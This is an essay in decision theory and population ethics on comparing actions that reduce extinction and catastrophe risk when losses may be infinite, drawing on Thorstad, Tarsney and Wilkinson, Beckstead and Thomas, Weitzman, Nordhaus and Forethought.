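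Growth makes extinction more severe. If each century is worth v more than the last, the severity is v/r², and removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv/r. The value of even a fractional reduction then grows without limit as r falls. Growth also provides an example of unequal severities that nearly cancel. A permanent stagnation that held every century's value at v would have a severity of v/r² − v/r, which is v/r less than that of extinction. That gap grows without bound as r falls, but the ratio of the two severities is 1 − r, which tends to 1.

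The ratio changes when the actions have lasting effects. Suppose the risk is 10% in every century, A lowers it to 9% forever and B lowers it to 8% forever. The world is worth 9v if nobody acts, about 10.1v after A and 11.5v after B. The benefits are about 1.1v and 2.5v, so A is worth 4/9 as much as B, not half. By Thorstad's formula, removing a fraction f of the risk in all centuries is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. The ratio therefore stays at 4/9 if A and B remove a tenth and a fifth of a smaller risk. The ratio is below 1/2 because making later centuries safer also increases what humanity would lose by dying out in this one, and B makes them safer than A does. The severity is therefore no longer the same for both actions.

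Removing all risk from every century would have infinite value in this model. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad accepts this result but adds that nobody has proposed an action that could remove all that risk. Thorstad also doubts that humans could create infinite value in other ways, since light from Earth can only ever reach a finite amount of space.

### When the expected loss is infinite or undefined

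Other models use more realistic assumptions about risk and growth. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* covers 20 combinations of risk and growth, including value that grows with the cube of time and risk that declines over time. The value of reducing extinction risk is finite in all 20, even over an infinite time horizon.

These results depend on the risk never approaching zero. If every year carries at least some fixed minimum risk, the chance of survival eventually shrinks faster than value grows in any of these scenarios. Even a minimum that seems low can imply a short future. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 every year, humanity has about a 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of lasting another million years.

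Rethink Priorities also conclude that a minuscule credence in any one scenario won't overshadow the rest. That is reasonable if every scenario has a finite value, but not if one of them has an infinite value.

The expected length of the future can be infinite even if humanity is certain to die out. *Evaluating the Infinite* explains that this can happen when the extinction risk is constant but we don't know how low it is. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. The chance of surviving one century is then 1/2, two centuries 1/3, and n centuries 1/(n + 1). The expected number of centuries is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without bound, though slowly. The first million terms add up to only about 13.4. Any range that starts at zero gives an infinite total, because the longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the risk was low all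 along.

Even then, the benefits of A and B can be finite. Suppose the unknown risk is the same in every century, including this one, and is equally likely to be anything up to 20%, so it averages 10%. A removes a tenth of this century's risk, which brings the average down to 9%. B removes a fifth, which brings it down to 8%. The average severity, which is the average of v/r, is infinite. But A is worth 0.1v at every possible level of risk, so its expected benefit is 0.1v. B's is 0.2v. If we multiplied the average reduction by the average severity, we would wrongly conclude that both benefits were infinite, because extinction is most severe when there is least risk to remove.

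The benefits are infinite if we know that this century's risk is 10% and are uncertain only about later centuries. The loss we are trying to avoid then grows without bound as we count more centuries, but A's benefit is half of B's however many we count.

Wilkinson gives a reason to doubt that the risk has a minimum. If humanity spreads through space, the expansion of the universe will eventually carry its settlements so far apart that a disaster in one can't affect the others. Extinction would then require a separate disaster in every settlement, which becomes less likely as their number grows. Some exotic physical event might destroy them all at once, but Wilkinson replies that we should give some probability to such events being impossible.

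To model this future, Wilkinson assumes that each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and that total value is proportional to the combined number of years that the settlements last. The average year could be good or bad. As in the earlier case, every possible future then has a finite value, but the expected value is undefined. Wilkinson describes the model as very speculative, but if it has any chance of being right, the expected value of the future as a whole is undefined too.

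The answer we get by taking a limit depends on how we approach it. Suppose good and bad futures are equally likely, and we ignore every future better than +N or worse than −N. The average of the rest is zero at every N. If we kept good futures up to +4N and bad ones down to −N, the average would always be positive. Reversing the two cut-offs would make it negative. Wilkinson defends removing equal shares of probability from each end as the only approach that always values a symmetric gamble at its midpoint. That principle is sensible, but it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the idea of a limit.

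If we count extinction as zero and ignore the same extreme futures whichever action we take, A's benefit is 0.01 times the average value of the remaining futures, and B's is 0.02 times that average. The ratio of A's benefit to B's is 1/2 unless the average is zero. The cut-offs for extreme futures don't affect this ratio, but they can determine whether survival is good or bad on average, and so whether B is better or worse than A.

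### Infinite worlds that we can only partly change

In the cases so far, the loss itself was infinite or undefined. A finite loss in an infinite universe raises a different problem, because the total stays infinite whatever we do. Tarsney and Wilkinson deal with this by comparing options one location at a time, where a location can be a person or a position in space and time.

To compare two outcomes, we subtract the second's value from the first's at each location, then add up the differences. If the sum is positive whatever order we add them in, the first outcome is better. Suppose one world has values of 0, 1, 1 at three locations, another has 1, 0, 0, and both have a value of 1 at every other location. The differences are −1, 1 and 1 at the three locations and zero everywhere else, so they add up to 1. The first world is therefore better, although both totals are infinite. Colyvan's theory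 subtracts in a similar way, but across states rather than locations.

For uncertain options, Tarsney and Wilkinson look at how each option changes the probabilities. Let P₁(v, l) be the chance that the first option produces value v at location l, and P₂(v, l) the chance that the second does. The first option is better if this sum, taken over every value and location, is positive in whatever order we add its terms:

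Σ v × [P₁(v, l) − P₂(v, l)]

When we compare two options, we can ignore every location to which both give the same chances of the same values. If extinction would be a finite loss of S in an infinite universe, A is better than doing nothing by 0.01S and B by 0.02S, so the ratio is 1/2. We subtract at each location, where the values are finite, so we never have to calculate ∞ − ∞.

Tarsney and Wilkinson think we can probably affect only a finite part of the universe. The effects of our actions can't travel faster than light, and the heat death of the universe should eventually end life as we know it. Some versions of the leading cosmological model imply that random fluctuations will go on producing conscious beings forever after that, and our actions may influence which ones appear. But we can't predict how, so each location has the same prospects whichever action we choose, and we can still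 ignore this influence.

They don't rule out larger effects. Our descendants might learn to create new universes or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time. Any action that makes humanity more likely to survive would then make infinitely many lives more likely. In one of their examples, an infinite population has a 50% chance of existing under one option and a 51% chance under another, and each life would be worth 1. The 51% chance is better because each possible person adds 0.01 to the sum, which grows without bound whatever order we add them in.

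We can treat the base case in the same way. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 0.01 for each possible person and B adds 0.02, so after any number of people A has added half as much as B. The principle itself implies only that B is better than A. To get 1/2, we also have to take the limit of the ratios.

The principle needs a small change to handle some improvements. Suppose an infinite population has a 10% chance of existing, and an action makes it slightly more likely that everyone's life is worth 2 instead of 1. The action is clearly good, but the sum contains infinitely many positive terms for the lives worth 2 and infinitely many negative terms for the lives worth 1, so its value depends on the order in which they are added. Tarsney and Wilkinson fix this by measuring every life from a baseline of 1. Only the lives worth 2 then contribute, so the sum is positive in any order.

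Changing the baseline doesn't help when the future population would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. If half the lives are worth 1 and half are worth −1, raising the chance that this population exists adds infinitely many positive and negative terms to the sum. The total grows ever more positive if we add two good lives for every bad one, and ever more negative if we add two bad lives for every good one. As with Wilkinson's cut-offs, A's total stays half of B's in either order, but which action is better depends on the order. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that such options may be impossible to compare, unless we can use the lives' locations in space and time to justify an order.

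The essay *eternal futures and finite agency* objects to dividing the universe into parts we can and can't affect. It argues that longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future matters most) assumes that past, present and future all exist in the same way, and questions how anyone could change the future if that were true. This is a weak objection to the method of comparison, because the formula uses only the probability of each result given each action, and those probabilities can differ between actions even if the future already exists.

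The choice of locations is a more serious difficulty. Suppose locations are people, and A and B would predictably lead to infinite populations with no members in common. The principle gives people who never exist a value of zero, so everyone in A's population counts in favour of A and everyone in B's counts in favour of B. The sum then depends on the order in which we add people up, and B's higher chance of survival doesn't settle the comparison. If locations are instead positions in space and time, and both populations would occupy the same positions, B's higher chance counts in its favour at every position. Tarsney and Wilkinson report that in infinite worlds, we can't always count both an improvement for every person and an improvement at every position as better. Whether B ranks above A may therefore depend on which kind of location we choose.

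## The case for keeping severity finite

We could require every catastrophe to have a finite severity. S / S would then always equal 1, and we could compare actions without hyperreal numbers, relative utilities or a choice of locations.

The continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory rules out infinite severity, but someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad will reject that axiom. To persuade them, a defender of finite severity has to show that infinite stakes lead to bad decisions. The usual objection is that they lead to fanaticism, where avoiding any chance of an infinite loss, however small, outweighs any certain, modest good. A fanatical government would let a million people die to lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9999999%.

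### Putting a ceiling on severity

To keep expected severity finite, we need a ceiling that no loss can exceed, however many people it affects. Decision theorists call this bounded utility. Making each possible loss finite isn't enough, because St Petersburg losses are all finite and their expected value is still infinite. Without a ceiling, even a tiny chance of St Petersburg losses is worse than any finite loss, which violates the continuity axiom. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace the link between bounded utility and this axiom to 1965 work by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

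As an example, suppose the severity of losing n lives is n / (n + 10 billion). This approaches 1 as n grows but never passes it, so we can give infinitely many deaths a severity of exactly 1:

| Lives lost | Severity | Benefit of A | Benefit of B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.444 | 0.0044 | 0.0089 | 1/2 |
| 1 trillion | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 | 1/2 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.999999 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 1/2 |
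| infinitely many | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 1/2 |

Severity cancels in every row. The ceiling also makes all very large losses nearly equal, so severity almost cancels between different catastrophes too. For example, lowering the chance of a trillion deaths by one percentage point is worth 99% as much as lowering the chance of infinitely many deaths by one point.

That near-equality is hard to accept. With this function, a 10% chance of infinitely many deaths is better than a 10.2% chance of a trillion deaths, because the expected losses are 0.100 and 0.101.

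In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord objects that people who adopt a ceiling to get rid of infinities also change their values in finite cases. They can no longer hold that an extra happy life adds the same value however many other lives there are. In the example, a billion deaths count about 9,000 times as much when nobody else dies as when a trillion other people do. Ord thinks it is rash to accept such changes just to avoid infinities, since hyperreal numbers can handle them. This is a good reply to people who want a ceiling for mathematical convenience, but it has less force against those who want one to avoid fanaticism, because Ord's own theory is fanatical.

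### Timid and reckless theories

Beckstead and Thomas show that avoiding fanaticism has a drawback even when every stake is finite. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then for one with about a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer, and dies that night.

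A theory is reckless if it implies that any sure gain is worse than a chance, however tiny, of some large enough finite gain. Someone who holds a reckless theory would trade the first ticket for the last. A theory is timid if it implies that a slight drop in the probability of some gain can outweigh any finite increase in its size, so at least one of the devil's bargains isn't worth taking. To avoid both, we would have to reject transitivity, the axiom that lets us chain these comparisons together. If we rank options by expected value, our theory is timid if value has an upper bound and reckless if it doesn't.

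The same choice arises for losses. Someone who prefers a 10% chance of infinitely many deaths to a 10.2% chance of a trillion deaths is being timid about losses. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of timidity especially implausible, because extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they add up.

Saying that losses can be as large as we like but are always finite doesn't keep infinite severity out, as Beckstead and Thomas's argument shows. If a person's theory is reckless, then for any finite loss x and any small probability p, there is a finite loss y so large that a chance p of y is worse than x for certain. An infinite loss would be worse than y, so a chance p of an infinite loss is also worse than x for certain. This is true for every x and p, so the person has to treat an infinite loss as infinitely bad.

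Beckstead and Thomas call this "infinity obsession". It would have no practical effect if the probability of an infinite outcome were exactly zero, but they argue that current cosmology doesn't justify assigning zero. If we add one more dominance principle, a lower chance of the infinite loss is always better, however much finite value we give up to get it, just as it was with hyperreal severities.

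They illustrate the problem with a future society that is almost certain it can never achieve infinite value. It could build a finite utopia or spend its resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If its members were obsessed with infinity, they would probably choose to keep looking as long as any doubt remained. Today the obsession might change our choices less, because a civilisation that survives and flourishes does well in finite terms and is also best placed to achieve infinite value. But it would still change our reasons. For example, our main reason to avoid smoking might become the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value.

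Timidity also has problems. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We change it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise, which seems much better. We then repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by 10 and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first, but a theory that is timid about saving lives can imply that it isn't.

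Timidity also makes our choices depend on events we can't affect. In the earlier example, a billion deaths on Earth would count about 9,000 times less if a trillion people had died in a remote galaxy long ago.

Ignoring very small probabilities is another way to avoid recklessness, but it wouldn't help in the base case, because chances of 8% to 10% are too large to ignore. It also creates a sharp threshold. If we ignore the best outcomes when their combined chance is below 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough finite gain can still be better than any sure gain.

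Someone who finds a ceiling plausible may still be committed to recklessness. Suppose they are 99% confident in a theory with a ceiling and 1% confident in one without. If they treat this uncertainty like any other and maximise expected utility across the theories, their overall utility is a weighted sum of the two, which has no ceiling because the second theory has none. Beckstead and Thomas note that we could instead act on whichever theory we find most likely, but a defender of finite severity then needs a separate argument for doing so.

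### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists encountered a similar problem in the study of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit to people two centuries from now. The answer depends on the average value of that extra unit across possible futures. An extra unit is worth more when people have less. In Weitzman's numerical examples, its value is 1/C², where C is future consumption as a share of today's, so it is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of our consumption as it is to us.

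If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve and we know how wide the curve is, this average is finite. But we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, which include few or no extreme disasters. Allowing for that uncertainty gives the distribution a fat tail, so as disasters get worse, their probability falls too slowly to keep the average finite.

For example, suppose consumption could fall by a factor of eʸ, with a likelihood proportional to 1/y¹⁰. An extra unit of consumption would then be worth e²ʸ. The product of the likelihood and the value is about 0.05 when y is 10, 23,000 when y is 20, and 190 billion when y is 30. The average therefore grows without limit as we include more extreme disasters. The expected loss from climate change is unbounded for the same reason. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

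When y is 10, people have 1/22,000 of today's consumption, which nobody could survive on. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation ends, and derives it from how much people would pay to avoid that outcome. Estimates of the value of a human life are around 100 times annual consumption per person, and Weitzman assumes that civilisation is worth much more. Extending one of his examples shows how much the choice matters:

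| Value of civilisation, in years of consumption per person | Minimum consumption, as a share of today's | Share of consumption worth paying to remove a 0.5% chance of its end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The expected loss is now finite, but its size depends on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. Weitzman concludes that replacing infinity with an arbitrary large number doesn't solve the problem.

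This is a serious problem for deciding how much to spend. It also affects comparisons between disasters of different sizes, though not the base case, where the value of civilisation, λ, cancels. Suppose option A lowers the chance that civilisation ends by one percentage point, and option B lowers the chance of a 95% fall in consumption by two points. With Weitzman's utility function, the fall in consumption has a severity of 19, so A is worth λ/38 times as much as B. That is about 2.6 times if λ is 100 and 26 times if λ is 1,000.

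Weitzman uses something like the cancellation claim when he compares catastrophes. He lists half a dozen dangers whose worst cases might be as bad as those of climate change, including pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation, and compares some of them mainly by probability. Using studies available in 2007, he estimates the chance of more than 20°C of eventual warming at very roughly 1%, thousands of times higher than the chance of a very large asteroid impact over the next two centuries. This comparison supports giving climate change priority only if the worst cases are about equally bad.

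### Replies to Weitzman

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. A fat tail alone doesn't make the average value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. Suppose the likelihood of consumption falling to a small share c of today's level is proportional to cᵏ, and an extra unit is then worth 1/cᵅ. The average is finite as long as α is less than k + 1.

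Nordhaus's estimates of k range from about 2.3 to 4.5, based on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and on a separate set of economic disasters. If k is 3, α would have to be at least 4, twice the value in Weitzman's examples. This evidence is limited because Weitzman's fat tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme poverty much more likely than in Nordhaus's model. The worst decades of individual countries are also poor evidence about the collapse of the whole world economy.

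Nordhaus also rejects the assumption that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society that accepted that assumption would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. This is the argument from fanaticism again, and it is the most direct reason to keep severity finite. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

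Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. This limit would make the expected loss finite. Weitzman had already answered this kind of argument by pointing out that even if warming has a limit, we don't know how much damage extreme heat would do. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. His argument about the minimum level of consumption doesn't depend on a literal infinity, so a limit on warming doesn't fully answer it.

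Nordhaus points out that an infinite expected loss needn't affect the choice between policies. Suppose the largest asteroids cause an infinite expected loss but no policy can stop them. That part of the loss is the same whatever we do, so we can choose a policy by its effect on smaller asteroids. We have to remove the shared part before adding up the totals, as in Tarsney and Wilkinson's comparisons of infinite worlds.

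An infinite value for the next unit of consumption also doesn't mean we should give up everything for the future. Suppose a store of goods would survive any disaster. Once it held 1% of today's consumption, future consumption could never fall below 1%, so an extra unit would be worth at most 10,000 times what it is worth now. We could then weigh further saving against the consumption we would give up today, in the usual way. However, no real store is certain to survive every disaster.

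### Finite severities that aren't equal

Even when all severities are finite, they cancel only if they are equal, and catastrophes can differ greatly in how much of the future they destroy.

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, ignores these differences. It recommends maximising the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues against the rule by dividing an action's value into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing, and K₀ the average value of the future if we avoid it. If an action changes these to P₁ and K₁, and a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the action's value is:

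(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first part comes from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving futures better or worse. In Forethought's example, a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable at all times. The first part is 0.01K₀ and the second is −0.05K₀, so the world government would do more harm than good, even though someone following Maxipok would choose it.

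The second part also matters when we choose between ways of preventing harm. Suppose the future is worth V if all goes well, and at most one of these setbacks can happen:

| Action | Setback | Share of V lost | Change in probability | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | extinction | 100% | 10% to 9% | 0.010V |
| B | permanent dictatorship | 30% | 10% to 8% | 0.006V |
| C | permanently flawed institutions | 5% | 50% to 20% | 0.015V |

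A lowers the probability of its setback half as much as B lowers the probability of its own, but A does more good. B would be better only if the dictatorship destroyed more than half of the future's value. If we used Barrett's threshold method and counted every loss above 25% as an equal catastrophe, B would score twice as high as A, and C would score zero although it does the most good. To compare these actions correctly, we need the ratios between the losses, but not a figure for V.

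Maxipok would work well if almost every likely future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and we couldn't move the future anywhere in between. Forethought calls this claim Dichotomy. If it were true, every existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of V, so we could compare catastrophes by their probabilities alone.

One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually become a nearly ideal one. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Societies could therefore settle permanently at many levels of value.

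Another argument assumes that value has a ceiling. If an ordinary utopia is close to the ceiling, most futures in which humanity survives are about equally good. But this requires a ceiling low enough that most of these futures come near it and high enough that today's world doesn't. Forethought also doubts that badness has a limit, since a future full of suffering seems about ten times as bad if ten times as many beings suffer. If goodness has a ceiling and badness doesn't, even a very small chance of a terrible future could make humanity's survival bad on average. A and B would then both do harm, B twice as much as A.

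Even with a ceiling, large catastrophes may differ in severity. If the universe contains an enormous population, anything that happens to humanity changes the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve with a ceiling is almost straight, so a catastrophe that destroys twice as many lives is about twice as bad.

The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources might be so much better than all others that only nearly ideal futures have significant value. Forethought is undecided about the premise but replies that different groups might divide the resources of space. If half of those resources went to groups that used them in the best way, the future would have about half of its possible value. Increasing that share by a few percentage points would do good even if it didn't prevent an existential catastrophe.

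Forethought considers other kinds of permanent effects at least as likely this century as extinction, for example if advanced AI systems enforced a constitution indefinitely or if the groups that first settled other star systems could defend them forever. This is a reply to defenders of Maxipok who say that smaller improvements will fade because only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. If smaller losses can last as long as the effects of extinction, we have to compare their severity as well as their probability.

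## How each treatment ranks the same risk-reduction actions

In the base case, every treatment except the extended reals ranks B above A, so the example can't show where the others disagree. Four further cases vary the severities, the costs, the size of the reduction and its side effects:

- Unequal severities: one catastrophe would cause a loss of 1 unit a year forever, and another would cause 2. Action A lowers the chance of the lesser catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Action B lowers the chance of the greater one by 1.5 points.
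- Unequal costs: two programmes each lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. One costs $1 billion and the other costs $3 billion.
- Tiny reduction: one action lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. The alternative saves a billion lives for certain.
- Risky precaution: an action lowers the chance of one catastrophe by 2 points but raises the chance of an equally bad one by 1 point.

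In each case, some chance of catastrophe remains whatever we do, and at most one catastrophe can happen. The finite treatments replace ω with a large finite S. The last row uses the earlier function with a ceiling, n / (n + 10 billion), and assumes that at least a trillion lives would be lost in each catastrophe.

| Treatment | Unequal severities | Unequal costs | Tiny reduction | Risky precaution |
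|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reals | tie | tie | tie | tie with doing nothing |
| Hyperreals | B | cheaper programme | lower the risk | act |
| Relative utilities | B, for someone who finds the greater loss twice as bad | cheaper programme | lower the risk | act |
| Lexical ranking | B, if the losses score 1 and 2 | cheaper programme | lower the risk | act |
| Limits | B | cheaper programme | lower the risk | act |
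| Finite, no ceiling | B | cheaper programme | depends on S | act |
| Finite, with a ceiling | A | cheaper programme | save the lives | act |

### Must two infinite losses be equal?

With hyperreal severities of ω and 2ω, A is worth 0.02ω and B is worth 0.015 × 2ω = 0.03ω. B is worth 1.5 times as much, although it lowers the probability by less. Counting the losses over N years gives 0.02N for A and 0.03N for B, so the ratio is 1.5 for every N and in the limit.

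*Evaluating the Infinite* points out that the extended reals make all infinite values of the same sign equal. They therefore can't represent this difference, and both actions tie with doing nothing.

Relative utilities and lexical rankings can express the difference, but someone has to say how the two losses compare. B is better whenever the greater loss is more than 4/3 times as bad as the lesser one. To test this, we can ask someone whether they would rather face the lesser catastrophe for certain or a 75% chance of the greater one, with no catastrophe otherwise. If the 75% chance seems worse to them, they should choose B. Anyone who considers the two losses equal, as infinite rewards are under Bartha's Parallax Postulate, should choose A.

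A ceiling on severity can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the lesser catastrophe would kill n people and the greater one 2n. With the function in the table, B is better only if n is below 10 billion. If both catastrophes would kill infinitely many people, both severities are 1, so A is worth 0.020 and B is worth 0.015. The ceiling keeps every severity finite, but infinite losses still count as equal, much as they do in the extended reals.

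Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, opposes the view that every plausible moral theory has such a ceiling. He cites Bradley Monton, who argues that the well-being of extra orphans matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. On Monton's view, a catastrophe that harms twice as many people in the same way is twice as bad, and B is the right choice.

The main argument for equality is Hájek's point that adding anything to the best possible reward must leave its value unchanged. If extinction were the worst possible loss, its severity would seem to need the same property. Hájek and Jackson report Sylvia Wenmackers's reply that larger numbers on a utility scale needn't correspond to any real state or reward. The number 2ω can exist even if no catastrophe is that bad. Someone could therefore give extinction a severity of ω, hold that nothing is worse, and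 still count a permanent tyranny as a loss of ω/2.

If the losses consist of yearly amounts, we can compare them by those amounts, so 2 units a year is twice as bad as 1. If the losses are indivisible, we can compare them only by a preference like the one in the 75% test, and people may reasonably have different preferences.

### Do finite costs still count?

In the hyperreals, the two programmes leave total expected losses of 0.09ω + 1 and 0.09ω + 3, in billions of dollars, so the cheaper one is better by exactly $2 billion. The gap is also $2 billion at every stage of a limit. In a lexical ranking, the programmes tie on the chance of extinction, so the cheaper one ranks higher.

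The finite difference counts even when the size of the infinite loss is unclear. *Evaluating the Infinite* takes the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose value depends on the ultrafilter, and adds 7 to one of its terms. The new total is 7 higher under every ultrafilter.

Relative utilities are less informative here because they don't distinguish the two programmes. The relative utility of the expensive programme to the cheap one, measured from extinction, is 1, because any real chance of extinction outweighs $2 billion. But Bartha's axiom about better prizes still ranks the cheaper one higher, since people are $2 billion better off whenever humanity survives.

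Dominance supports the same verdict. If both programmes prevent extinction in the same states, the cheaper one is at least as good in every state and better in most. Chen and Rubio add that indifference in such cases violates the independence axiom. Their three coin-toss bets tied in the extended reals, but their surreal values are 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000, which ranks them as dominance requires. Under Lehmann's rule, which ignores infinitesimal differences, the two programmes would still tie. Anyone who accepts that rule, or the extended reals, has to explain why spending $2 billion for no benefit is no worse than keeping the money.

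However, if severity is infinite, a finite cost matters only when two programmes reduce the risk by exactly the same amount. If the expensive programme lowered the chance of extinction by even one in a trillion more than the cheap one, it would be infinitely better. No one can estimate extinction risks that precisely, so an exact tie would almost never occur.

Treating each reduction as a range, such as 0.8 to 1.2 points, would make it unclear which programme lowers the risk more. An analyst would then need a further rule to choose by cost, since overlapping ranges don't show that the reductions are equal. A better reason to care about cost is that money can also reduce the risk. If the $2 billion saved could pay for two more programmes as good as the cheap one, choosing the cheap one would be infinitely better. How much the cost matters depends on what else the money would buy.

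### May we drop the continuity axiom?

If extinction has a severity of ω, even a one-in-a-trillion reduction in its risk has infinite value, so it outweighs saving a billion lives. Lexical rankings and relative utilities also rank the risk reduction higher.

In the extended reals, the two actions tie because other extinction risks remain, so the expected loss is infinite whichever action we take. Taking neither action, which lets the billion people die and does nothing about extinction, has the same infinite expected loss.

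When severity is finite, the answer depends on whether it exceeds 10²¹ lives:

| Severity of extinction (lives) | Expected lives saved by the tiny reduction | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.008 | save a billion lives |
| 10¹⁷ | 100,000 | save a billion lives |
| 10²¹ | 1 billion | equally good |
| 10⁵² | 10⁴⁰ | lower the risk |

If we treat infinite severity as a limit, the tiny reduction becomes the better choice only once we count losses of more than 10²¹ lives. At 100 million new lives a year, humanity would take 10 trillion years to reach that number. It would reach only 10¹⁷ lives in a billion years, which is roughly how long Earth should stay habitable. With the ceiling, the tiny reduction is never the better choice, because it is worth at most one trillionth, while saving a billion lives is worth about 0.09 if nobody else dies.

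The infinite treatments that recommend the tiny reduction all violate the continuity axiom. Baker concludes that using Chen and Rubio's surreal numbers to handle infinite stakes makes options comparable again but does not remove fanaticism. He thinks lexical rankings have the same weakness.

Adding an exception for small risks isn't straightforward. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* observes that unless a rule accepts some catastrophic risk, any increase in that risk, however small, could outweigh any benefit. It also argues that two types of exception each violate a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should satisfy. One danger is that small increases add up. A rule that ignored every increase below one in a million would permit 100,000 increases of just under that size, which together could raise the risk by almost 10 percentage points.

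Hájek and Jackson describe a way to get the infinite verdict without giving up continuity. Pascal wanted an argument that would work for everyone who gives God's existence a positive probability. He could address only finitely many people, so there is a lowest probability among them. A large enough finite reward would persuade even the person who holds it.

The same reasoning applies to a finite list of actions. Suppose any two unequal risks differ by at least one in a trillion, and no two actions' finite benefits differ by more than a billion lives. A severity of 10²² lives then ranks the actions exactly as an infinite severity would, because even a one-in-a-trillion difference in risk is worth 10 billion lives.

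For any such list, we therefore only have to decide whether severity is above 10²¹ lives, not whether it is infinite. The answer depends on how long humanity could last, how many people could live, and whether each extra life adds the same value. Hájek and Jackson also allow a utility to be a range from a large finite number up to infinity. Someone whose range for the severity of extinction starts above 10²¹ lives can choose the tiny reduction without knowing whether the loss is infinite.

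Continuity matters when someone wants the verdict to hold for every chance, however small. Measurement can't settle that disagreement, which depends on whether fanaticism seems worse than the ceilings and thresholds that avoid it. Baker gives one reason to doubt that rationality requires a ceiling. It seems reasonable to value every extra happy day of life equally and to be neutral about risk, and someone who does both has no upper limit on utility.

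The example of the tiny reduction also assumes that we know an action's overall effect on extinction risk to within one in a trillion. Saving a billion lives would almost certainly raise or lower that risk by more than that. If it lowered the risk by two in a trillion, every treatment that gives absolute priority to the infinite loss would rank saving the lives above the tiny reduction. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose a related reply to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. They call it the "many muggers" response and model it on the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager.

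### When the precaution may bring catastrophe

The many-gods objection is that some other god might punish the people who follow Pascal's advice. In a 2002 paper, *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Neil Manson used it against a strong form of the precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell explain his argument in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). Manson finds three parts in every version of the principle: a harm that an activity might cause, a standard for how much we must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy. In the version he calls the catastrophe principle, the harm is catastrophic, and the mere possibility that the activity would cause it is enough to require the remedy.

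Pascal's Wager has the same structure if we read it as a precaution against eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to avoid future harm. A precaution might likewise cause its own catastrophe. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) retells Manson's example, in which cutting greenhouse gas emissions leads to a worldwide depression, militarist governments and nuclear war. *Pascal and decision theory* (2003) describes a similar pair of dangers, both ending in human extinction. The catastrophe principle would therefore forbid both high emissions and the cuts meant to prevent them.

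We could restrict the principle to remedies that carry no possibility of catastrophe. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on Manson's argument, replies that no remedy can meet this condition if every imaginable outcome has some positive probability.

A more common fix is to ignore far-fetched catastrophes. Hopster describes several versions of this, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Stephen Gardiner's restriction to "realistic outcomes". Turner and Hartzell warn that the more evidence we demand before taking a threat seriously, the less the precautionary principle can help when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it.

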